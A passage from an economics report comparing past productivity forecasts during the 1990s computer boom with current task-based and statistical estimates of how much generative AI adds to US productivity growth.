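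The calculation has two problems, though neither removes the overlap. It uses the revised data of early 2000, which show higher growth rates than a forecaster would have seen in 1995. It also treats growth-accounting contributions as gross contributions, which is only roughly correct.

### The forecasts from 1995 to 2004

Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* describes economic forecasting models as "seriously off track" after 1995. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects forecasts published at the start of each year. The table gives its figures for CBO, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In that survey, the Philadelphia Fed asks private economists each February about productivity growth over the next ten years. CBO's figures cover about the same period, and the council's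 cover a somewhat shorter one.

| Forecast published in early | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Productivity growth accelerated in the mid-1990s, but the forecasts hardly moved until 1999. In *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, the economist N. Kundan Kishor compares the survey's forecasts with the growth that followed. The median forecast was about 1.5% from 1992 to 1998, but growth over the following ten years was between 2.1% and 2.7%.

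Much of this error came from the data. In early 1997, official figures showed that productivity had grown by only 0.7% a year over the previous decade. Later revisions raised the first estimate for 1996 from 0.8% to 2.7%. A forecaster who trusted the figures available in early 1997 had good reason to think growth was slowing. The survey's forecast was well above the recent average.

Edge and colleagues separate the effect of bad data from that of slow learning. They applied a Kalman filter to the data available in January 1997 and got trend growth of 1.0%. The same filter applied to the revised data of 2004 gives 1.7% for the same date. Better data would therefore have removed 0.7 percentage point of the error, but the estimate would still have been 0.4 to 1.0 point below the growth that followed. Roughly half the error came from the data and half from the method, which responds slowly because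 it relies on several years of evidence.

Part of the jump in forecasts in 2000 came from a change in how GDP was defined. The late-1999 revision of the national accounts began counting software as investment and made other changes. According to the council, these raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage point a year for 1987–94 and 0.2 point for 1995–98. Answering a special question that autumn, the survey's economists said they had raised their long-run growth forecasts by about 0.2 point on average because of the revision. The survey's productivity forecast rose by 0.7 point between 1999 and 2000, so perhaps a quarter of that increase came from the revision rather than from computers becoming more useful.

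### Greenspan's judgement in 1996

The Federal Reserve did not publish long-run growth projections in the 1990s, but in 1996 its chair, Alan Greenspan, argued that the official figures understated productivity growth. Profits were healthy and inflation was low despite a strong labour market, which would be hard to explain if workers were barely producing more per hour. Federal Reserve staff also found that, on the official measures, productivity in several service industries had been falling for years, which seemed implausible. The Fed left interest rates unchanged that autumn, although some of its policymakers wanted to raise them.

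The revision of 1996 growth from 0.8% to 2.7% largely vindicated Greenspan about that year. But the evidence from services was weaker support for a faster trend. If statisticians had been understating productivity in services for decades, past growth was also higher than it looked, and growth may not have accelerated at all.

Jorgenson and Stiroh ran a similar test for IT, recalculating growth on the assumption that software and communications equipment prices had fallen much faster than official figures showed. This raised estimated labour productivity growth in 1995–98 from 2.4% to 2.7%, but it raised the 1990–95 estimate by almost as much, so the acceleration stayed at about 1 percentage point. It also lowered estimated TFP growth in the later period from 0.99% to 0.85%, because it attributed more of the growth to capital. Better measurement can raise estimates of both past and present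 growth, and only the difference between them is a reason to expect faster growth than before.

Greenspan did have one advantage over the forecasters in the table. He had evidence from profits and prices that did not depend on the productivity statistics, whereas a filter or historical average of those statistics can only be as accurate as they are.

### Late to raise the trend and late to lower it

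By 2004 the survey's median forecast had reached 2.5%. The boom was ending, and according to Kishor, growth then fell to 1.3%. A forecaster who expected 2.5% a year for ten years and got 1.3% would have overestimated output per hour by about 12% after those ten years. The error was at least as large as the one in the 1990s, when forecasts were too low.

Economists who had studied the boom most closely also failed to predict its end. In 2008, Jorgenson and colleagues projected that private-sector productivity would grow by about 2.4% a year over the next decade, slightly below its average since 1995. ITIF puts growth since 2007 at 1.6% a year. By 2023, the survey's forecast had fallen to 1.3%, though productivity growth may already have been picking up again.

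CBO's forecast fits the pattern less closely. CBO raised it late, to a peak of 2.7% in January 2001, weeks before a recession began, and had cut it back to 2.2% a year later. That cut came before the survey's forecast peaked and just before two years of very fast growth. Even 2.2% was too high for the years after 2004.

A forecaster who ignored the computer debate and always used the postwar average of 2.2% would have had smaller errors than the survey in both periods. In the 1990s, that forecast would have been between 0.5 point too low and 0.1 point too high, while the survey was 0.6 to 1.2 points too low. After 2004, it would have been 0.9 point too high, while the survey was 1.2 points too high. This comparison benefits from hindsight because the average includes later years and revised data, and two episodes are too few to recommend a method. But it suggests that professional forecasters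 gave too much weight to the most recent decade.

### What carries over to AI

The risk of double-counting grew quickly as forecasters included computers in the growth trend. In 1995, adding IT's extra contribution of 0.72 point would have raised CBO's forecast from 1.3% to 2.0%, which was closer to actual growth. By 2001, CBO's baseline had risen to 2.7%, so the same addition would have brought the forecast to 3.4%, well above even the average of the boom years.

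Forecasters may be doing something similar with AI now. The survey's median forecast fell to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, and had risen to 1.8% by early 2026. If forecasters raised it because of AI, the latest forecast already includes part of AI's effect. If they were only responding to stronger recent data, whether the forecast includes any of that effect depends on what made the data stronger. The survey is published without an explanation of the forecast, so outsiders cannot tell why it rose.

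The 1994 projections show that small early effects can be a poor guide to later ones. Computers contributed little while they were a small part of the capital stock, and a careful extension of recent trends missed how much their contribution would grow within five years. The years after 2004 show that extending a boom is equally risky. Jorgenson and Stiroh had said in 2000 that continued growth depended on continued rapid progress in the industries that make IT.

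The comparison between computers and AI is weakest on how much of each technology's contribution the baseline already includes. Businesses had been using computers for decades by 1995, so measured growth included IT's past contribution, and economists could later calculate it. Generative AI contributed almost nothing to growth in most of the 25 years that CBO averages. Its implicit share of the forecast depends on how fast older technologies' contributions to growth fade, so there is no measured figure for AI equivalent to IT's 0.69 point.

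The errors in the data may also differ. In the 1990s a large part of the gain came from making computers, whose output statisticians could count and adjust for quality. Kishor suggests that AI's effects may appear first in services that are hard to measure, in which case the statistics could lag even further behind. But today's forecasters know how the 1990s turned out, so they may raise their forecasts sooner than forecasters did then, including when no boom follows.

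## From time saved on tasks to a national growth figure

Generative AI is too new for economists to calculate its contribution from national data, as they did for computers, so most estimates of its effect start with individual tasks. Researchers measure how much time AI saves on a task, estimate how much of the economy's work is similar, and multiply. Their estimates of the added growth range from less than 0.1 to almost 3 percentage points a year, mostly because they use different values for a few inputs.

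### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

growth of TFP = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving on that task)

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10%, TFP rises by 0.2%. The gain is the same whether the software replaces bookkeepers or helps them work faster, because only the size of the saving matters.

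Cheaper bookkeeping would also lead firms to move some workers and equipment to other tasks, and the formula leaves this out. In a competitive economy, workers and equipment are already where they are worth most, so moving a few of them after a small change adds almost nothing to output. After a large change, these moves do affect output, so the formula is only an approximation.

### Acemoglu's calculation

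The best-known application to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024). He uses other researchers' studies to estimate the two inputs the method requires, which are the share of work that AI affects and the average saving on that work.

Acemoglu bases the share of work on a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had the AI model GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks by how much of each one language models and related software could do. He counts a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20% of US work. But firms will use AI only where it pays. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that within ten years firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision. Acemoglu applies that percentage to every kind of AI because he has no better source, which leaves 4.6% of all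 tasks.

The saving comes from two studies of early chatbots. People given ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved problems 14% faster. The average is 27%. This is a saving on labour, which accounts for 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total costs is 14.4%. Multiplying everything together gives:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

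TFP is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years than it would be without current AI, or about 0.064 percentage points a year. Acemoglu considers even this an upper bound. Diagnosing a patient is harder for AI to learn than drafting a letter, because success is harder to observe and depends more on context. If AI saves only 7% of labour on such harder tasks, the ten-year TFP gain falls to 0.53%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more, and Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.56% over the decade.

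Different versions of the paper give slightly different results. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a TFP gain of at most 0.71%. The version that the journal *Economic Policy* published online that October gives 0.66%. The journal later placed it in a 2025 issue, so some papers cite the 0.66% estimate as Acemoglu (2025).

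### Changing one input at a time

Because the inputs are multiplied together, the effect of each is easy to see. The table shows the results of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, and then of combining the three largest changes.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 36%, after adding a study of programmers | 0.89% |
| Firms profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks | 0.9% |
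| 42% of work is exposed | 1.4% |
| Labour saving of 80% | 2.0% |
| Firms profitably automate every exposed task | 2.9% |
| The last three changes together | 18% |

Acemoglu considered the second and third rows and concluded that the gain would still be modest. The last row is equivalent to about 1.7 percentage points a year, 27 times Acemoglu's estimate, although no single change raises the total as much as fivefold. Economists who disagree moderately about several inputs can therefore reach very different estimates.

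The 42% comes from Arnon's Penn Wharton estimate, whose assumptions Cunningham (2025) lists in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft survey of published estimates. Arnon keeps Acemoglu's 23% but counts twice as much work as exposed. That change alone raises Acemoglu's total to 1.4%, close to Arnon's 1.5% by 2035. The remaining differences are that Arnon's labour savings grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, which raises the estimate, and that only 40–50% of workers use AI by the end of the first decade, which lowers it.

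Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or about 7% over ten years. They could not have reached that figure by changing only one input. Even if AI did 4.6% of the economy's tasks at no cost, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of only 4.6%.

Aghion and Bunel also made estimates from historical analogies instead of tasks. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States around the turn of the century, productivity growth rises by 0.8 percentage points a year. If it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, growth rises by 1.3 points. These figures are especially hard to add to a forecast based on a long historical average, because the average may already include part of the boom used in the analogy.

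At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 point a year to US TFP growth. They assumed a saving of 30% on each task, but replacing Acemoglu's 27% with 30% raises his total only from 0.66% to 0.74%. The rest of the gap must come from how widely businesses use AI and from a more detailed model of the economy. In that model, cheaper legal or financial services also lower costs for the industries that buy them, which raises the total. But industries with fast productivity growth also tend to shrink as a share of GDP because their prices fall, which lowers it. An economy with very cheap software and expensive nursing spends more of its income on nursing, where productivity grows slowly.

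In a 2025 article summarised by Conversable Economist, the OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, compared with up to 1 to 1.5 points from information technology in the decade from the mid-1990s. Another OECD paper that year extended the method to all the G7 countries. It projected labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI, such as the United States and Britain. The projected gains were up to 50% smaller in several other members, where finance and information services, which are heavily exposed to AI, make up less of the economy.

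The annual figure also depends on the number of years over which the gain is spread. Misch and colleagues at the IMF expect AI to raise productivity in Europe by about 1% over five years, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. Over ten years, the same gain would be about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Estimates from conversations with Claude

The 80% saving in the table comes from Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude, its AI model. Claude then estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations and weighted them by working time and wages, counting tasks that did not appear in the sample as unaffected. The result was a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity, or 1.1 points in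 TFP. The estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve in the meantime.

Much of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from the saving per task. Anthropic measures savings in logarithms, so cutting a task to a fifth of its original time counts as ln 5, or about 1.6, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27. At that rate, a gain of 1.8 points a year requires the affected tasks to make up only about 11% of paid work, a little over twice Acemoglu's share.

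The logarithm matters when savings are large. Suppose a job has two tasks that each take half the day, and AI cuts the time for one by 80%. A worker who must do both in equal amounts now needs 60% of the day for the same work, so output per hour rises by 67%. The logarithmic formula gives a rise of 124%, because it assumes that the worker can do much more of the faster task and less of the slower one, and that customers want the result.

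The time savings are also doubtful. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long 1,000 software tasks took against recorded completion times, and they were only slightly less accurate than the developers' own estimates. But the test did not measure how much time AI saves on a task. Claude also could not see users checking or correcting its work after the conversation ended. Randomised trials have generally found smaller savings, and in some cases AI slowed people down.

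Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January, using a million conversations. Multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on the task lowered the gain from 1.8 points to 1.2. For companies that use Claude through their own software, the gain was 1.0. Anthropic then allowed for bottlenecks, which are tasks that a job requires but AI doesn't speed up. For example, a teacher can prepare lessons faster and still spend as long in the classroom. With both failed tasks and fairly strong bottlenecks included, the gain was 0.6 to 0.8 points.

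The main calculation includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations, an equally important choice described in a footnote of the same report. Anthropic chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points, so the larger sample doesn't independently confirm that number. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much tasks that appear in only a few conversations should count towards the national total.

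### From code to releases

Software development offers a direct test of how much output rises when tasks get faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

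Commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose by 40% when developers used tools that complete lines of code. The increase was 140% once they also used agents that write code alongside them, and 180% with agents that work independently. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of 1 would reproduce Anthropic's original formula, while at 0 extra code would be useless without proportionally more human work. Anthropic's bottleneck calculation used 0.5, so the software data suggest tighter limits than Anthropic assumed.

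The rise in releases is about a quarter of the rise in commits, measured in logarithms. If time savings turned into output at the same rate across the economy, Anthropic's 1.8 points would shrink to roughly 0.5. This is only an illustration, because a release can contain more or better work than before, which a count would miss. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the economic value.

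Evidence from consumers is weaker still. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them. GDP counts what buyers pay for, so neither commits nor new apps raise it by themselves.

### Why the 2023 inputs need updating

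The trials behind Acemoglu's 27% used ChatGPT-3.5 and a customer service assistant of similar age. The programming study in the table used a coding tool built on GPT-3. The oldest tools that Demirer and colleagues studied, which complete lines of code, date from the same period. The newer ones have more than four times as large an effect on commits. Releases also rose with each generation, though much more slowly. An estimate that assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities is therefore too low, even if bottlenecks are severe.

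Other inputs need updating as well. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% rises as AI gets cheaper, because more tasks become worth automating. Acemoglu calculated that annual cost declines of 10%, which he considered "quite aggressive", would raise the 23% to about 30%. The exposed share is less out of date because Eloundou and colleagues allowed for software that developers had yet to build on top of language models.

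Some researchers have tried to build progress into the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which each year of progress in the best models cut the time for professional tasks by a further 8%. Extending that trend gives an average productivity boost of 175% over the coming decade and, through Hulten's formula, a national gain of about 20%:

0.20 × 0.57 × 1.75 ≈ 0.20

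The first two numbers are the exposed share and labour's share of costs. The calculation omits Acemoglu's 23%, so it assumes that firms profitably use AI for every exposed task. Including the 23% would reduce the gain to 4.6%. The calculation also uses a rise in output per hour, 1.75, where Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64% of the time, and replacing 1.75 with 64% further reduces the gain to 1.7%. Better models are a good reason to raise Acemoglu's estimate, but they account for only a small part of the jump from 0.66% to 20%.

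The most recent work replaces a single estimate with scenarios. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, consider modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the scenario of substantial change, AI affects 30% of the work people do, they use it for 40% of that work, and it lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. Labour's share of income is 60%, so TFP rises by about 3%:

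0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

GDP in this scenario is 8.3% higher than without AI, far more than the TFP gain. When AI takes over work from people, the economy needs more equipment to do it, and the additional capital raises output. In Acemoglu's main calculation, GDP rises by only 1.75 times as much as TFP, so the two studies differ about investment as well as tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' other two scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% and 32% higher than without AI. They don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

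### Arguments about the method

Much of the criticism concerns what the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why Acemoglu's estimate is so far below those of many other economists. It begins with the model's four channels: AI can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. Acemoglu estimates gains from only the first two. On the third, he argues that generative AI affects different work from earlier automation. New tasks could have large benefits, but he doubts that developers are aiming for them and points out that some, such as making deepfakes, do harm.

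Acemoglu also leaves out faster scientific progress, because he considers large effects unlikely within ten years. Korinek and colleagues include it. In their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because research also needs physical work and new ideas accumulate slowly. They say their estimates of this effect are probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Leaving out scientific progress therefore makes little difference over a few years but could be a serious omission over a longer period.

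Another weakness is that the formula was designed for small changes. It works well for a saving of 14% on 4.6% of tasks, but much less well when AI does a large part of cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues use the formula for intuition and get their results by solving their full model. In the scenario of substantial change, the difference between the two methods is small, 3.2% against 2.9%.

Acemoglu defends using a simple framework because it makes anyone who expects a larger gain specify whether AI will affect more tasks, save more on each one, or work through a channel that the formula leaves out. Acemoglu also lists reasons the estimate could be too high. Few firms had invested in AI, and reorganising work around a new technology is slow and expensive. One study of digital technologies suggested that productivity could stay flat for 20 years before rising.

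The method is most useful for finding out what people disagree about. It produces weak forecasts because the input that affects the result most, the share of tasks that firms will profitably hand to AI, also has the least evidence behind it.

### What each estimate is measured against

Most of these estimates are gross contributions, since they compare the same work with and without AI. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) instead add AI's gains to a published forecast, CBO's projection of 1.5% annual productivity growth. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that such work is 60% of the economy, for a gain of 18% over ten years. In one projection, AI also speeds up innovation, which permanently raises annual growth by 1 percentage point. With both gains, output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third under CBO's projection alone.

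CBO first added a stated amount for AI in 2026, so the 1.5% growth figure had no explicit AI gain in it, though it may have included some implicitly. Adding the full gain to that figure is right only if productivity would have grown by 1.5% a year without AI.

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year. They describe the boost as similar in size to those from the electric motor and the personal computer. Cunningham's quotation of the estimate mentions no official forecast, and it most naturally reads as an increase over the recent average pace. The boost lasts for ten years "following widespread business adoption", which may not be the ten years that a current budget forecast covers.

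The Bank for International Settlements later assumed a gain of 1.5 points in its model, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues, so its figure does not independently support theirs.

The table lists the main estimates for the United States. Estimates marked "net" in the last column can be added to a forecast after subtracting any growth from AI that the forecast already includes. TFP figures also need converting before they are added to a forecast of GDP or labour productivity. In the OECD and Aghion–Bunel estimates, the effect on labour productivity is about one and a half times the effect on TFP.

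| Estimate | Points a year | Measure | Horizon | Compared with | Add to an official forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | just under 1.5 | Labour productivity | Ten years after wide adoption | Apparently recent growth | No, the comparison and dates differ |
| Baily and colleagues, May 2023 | 1.8, or 2.8 with faster innovation | Labour productivity | Ten years | CBO's 1.5% forecast | Only to that forecast, if it contained no AI |
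| Acemoglu, April 2024 draft | 0.07 | TFP | Ten years | No current AI | Net |
| Acemoglu, October 2024 | 0.064, or 0.05 with hard tasks | TFP | Ten years | No current AI | Net |
| Aghion and Bunel, June 2024 | 0.68 | TFP | Ten years | No AI | Net |
| OECD, December 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP | Ten years | No AI | Net |
| OECD, June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity | Ten years | No AI | Net |
| Arnon, September 2025 | 0.15 on average | TFP | To 2035 | No AI | Net |
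| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | Labour productivity | Ten years | Same tasks without AI | No, it assumes universal adoption |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, December 2025 | about 1.8 | Productivity, type unspecified | Ten years | Work without AI | No, it omits whether AI use is profitable |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.0–1.2, or 0.6–0.8 with bottlenecks | Labour productivity | Ten years | Same tasks without AI | No, it assumes universal adoption |
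| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in total | GDP | To 2030 | No AI, with GDP growing 2% a year | Only as a scenario, net |

CBO's forecast explicitly includes 0.1 point of business-sector TFP growth from AI, equivalent to about 0.075 point for the whole economy. Subtracting this from other estimates avoids counting it twice. Acemoglu's entire effect is smaller than that, so someone who accepts it has nothing to add to CBO's forecast and might lower it slightly. Arnon's average of 0.15 point leaves about 0.07 to add, and the OECD's 2024 range leaves roughly 0.2 to 0.5. These remainders assume that CBO's no-AI trend is right.

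## Whether AI is already in the productivity statistics

US productivity growth has picked up since 2022, and economists disagree about the cause. A forecast that starts from recent data already includes any gain from AI so far. But if growth rose for a temporary reason, such as firms getting more work out of their existing staff, the forecast will be too high because it extends that gain into the future.

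### The pickup since 2022

US labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 study by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A forecaster who assumed that 2.4% growth would continue, just before it fell back to 1.3%, would make almost the same mistake that forecasters made in 2004. Luck estimates that such a mistake could add roughly $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over the decade.

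The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that productivity was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Output rose by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.2%. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

These figures can change quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, then raised the estimate to 4.9% a month later, mainly because it had revised output. It also raised its estimate of growth over the year to 2.4%, from the 2.1% reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

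The pickup also began rather early for AI to have started it. Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, dates it to mid-2022 in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. ChatGPT was released that November, and AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Business formation and movement between jobs had increased during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. But AI may be contributing now even if something else started the pickup, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts.

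### Brynjolfsson's case for a take-off

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. Official revisions had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson called high output with much less labour "the hallmark of productivity growth" (quoted in Carrigan 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*). He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

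That is true by definition and doesn't identify the cause. The jobs revision was also a small part of the gain. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so 403,000 fewer raises output per worker by about 0.25%. The output figure for that quarter also looks weaker now. Data from August 2026 show business-sector output growing at an annual rate of only 2.2%, though this measure is narrower than GDP.

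The revised job count may be too low. The bureau corrects its employer survey with unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, a commentary on that quarter's figures, points out that many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the survey but leave them out of the insurance records. The correction then removes people who are still working from the count. If the share of workers missing from the insurance records rose in 2024 and 2025, productivity growth would look faster than it was.

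Brynjolfsson said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a lasting trend. Productivity has since continued to grow by more than 2% a year, which supports the claim of a revival but provides little evidence of its cause.

### Adjusting for utilisation

Output per hour also rises when people work harder in each hour or firms run their machines for longer. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a quarterly data series, corrects for these changes in utilisation. It estimates effort, which nobody observes directly, from hours per worker, because a firm that needs more from its existing staff usually lengthens their hours and raises the pace of work at the same time. It then subtracts utilisation growth from TFP growth to get the growth of utilisation-adjusted TFP, which is a better guide to technology.

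| Annualised growth, business sector | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% | 2.04% |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% | 1.10% |
| Utilisation | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% | 1.51% |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% | −0.42% |

Utilisation rose by more than TFP over the year, so utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%. CSIS had quoted adjusted TFP growth of 0.07% for the four quarters to early 2026, when labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. On both figures, better technology contributed essentially nothing to productivity growth. The contribution from utilisation cannot last, because there is a limit to how hard people and machines can work.

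However, four quarters are too few to show that technology has stalled. The economy's efficiency in using labour and capital is unlikely to have fallen at an annual rate of 2% in early 2026, so much of the quarterly movement must be noise. The figures also end before the strong third quarter.

A longer average is more informative. In a September commentary for the San Francisco Fed, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) reports that utilisation-adjusted TFP has grown 0.7% a year since 2023, compared with 0.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 2% from 1996 to 2004. Technology has therefore improved slightly faster since 2023 than in the previous period, but much more slowly than during the computer boom.

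### Labour hoarding as an alternative explanation

Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound. When firms later reduced this surplus, output per hour rose without any new technology. The national figures fit this account. Growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up.

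Labour-saving technology could produce the same national figures, so Luck compares industries using six measures of their exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicts which industries had the sharpest slowdown in hours growth after 2022, or where productivity accelerated up to 2024. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 does predict the slowdown in hours. It remains a strong predictor when Luck includes it in a regression with each AI measure, and the AI measures still predict nothing.

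This is stronger evidence against AI as the cause of the pickup than for labour hoarding. The hoarding measure predicts hours, and slower growth in hours raises productivity growth only if output growth doesn't slow by as much.

Hoarding also does not easily explain the level of productivity. A firm that keeps 100 workers when it has work for 95 is less productive until it lets five go, and then its productivity returns to where it would have been. But output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous cycle, and is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. A February 2026 Kansas City Fed analysis found that productivity was already above its pre-pandemic trend in late 2022 and then rose further above it. Hoarding could explain this only if firms already had many surplus workers in 2019, or are now short of staff and working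 their employees unusually hard.

The second possibility is consistent with the rise in utilisation. CSIS treats the utilisation figures as separate evidence that the gain is temporary, but the two overlap because surplus workers are by definition underused.

### Comparing industries by AI use

If AI caused the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use it most. Several economists have looked for this pattern, mostly using a Census Bureau survey of whether firms use AI.

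| Study | What it compares with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Acceleration in productivity up to 2024 | No relationship with any of six exposure measures |
| Kansas City Fed | Productivity growth, late 2023 to mid-2025 | Faster growth where more firms use AI |
| Kansas City Fed | Change in contribution to national growth since the 2010s | Very weak relationship |
| Syverson | Change in contribution, 2007–19 to 2019–25 | Positive, but possibly chance |
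| Li | Change in contribution, 2006–19 to 2024–25 | No general relationship |

The Kansas City Fed compares AI adoption with productivity across industries in two ways and gets different results. In the first comparison, industries with adoption rates 10 percentage points higher have productivity growth about 2 points faster. This comparison cannot separate AI's effect from older differences, because software companies had fast productivity growth long before generative AI. The second comparison uses the change since the 2010s in each industry's contribution to overall productivity growth, which makes it a better test of whether AI caused the pickup. Adoption explains less than 3% of the variation between industries in that comparison. The results differ partly because an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth.

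Syverson's result depends heavily on retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms use AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. But retail was among the largest contributors to the national gain in the Kansas City Fed's data, so leaving it out removes part of what the test is meant to explain. In Li's comparison, the contribution of professional services rose more than that of other industries, as one would expect if AI were responsible. The contributions of information, finance and education, which also use AI heavily, did not grow faster.

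The most favourable evidence comes from the information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing. In October, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reported that productivity there had grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Some of this growth may come from selling AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

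### What data ending in 2024 can show

The industry figures in the CSIS study end in 2024, when any effect of AI was probably too small to find. If a tenth of an industry's workers used AI heavily by then and each saved 5% of their time, the industry's output per hour would have risen by about 0.5% over two years. Productivity growth often differs between industries by several percentage points a year, so a regression would be unlikely to detect an effect that small.

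AI adoption was still limited well after 2024. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 17% of US firms used any kind of AI in March 2026. Half of workers had used it at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% did so daily. The coding agents that Demirer and colleagues linked to the largest increases in output also spread mostly after 2024.

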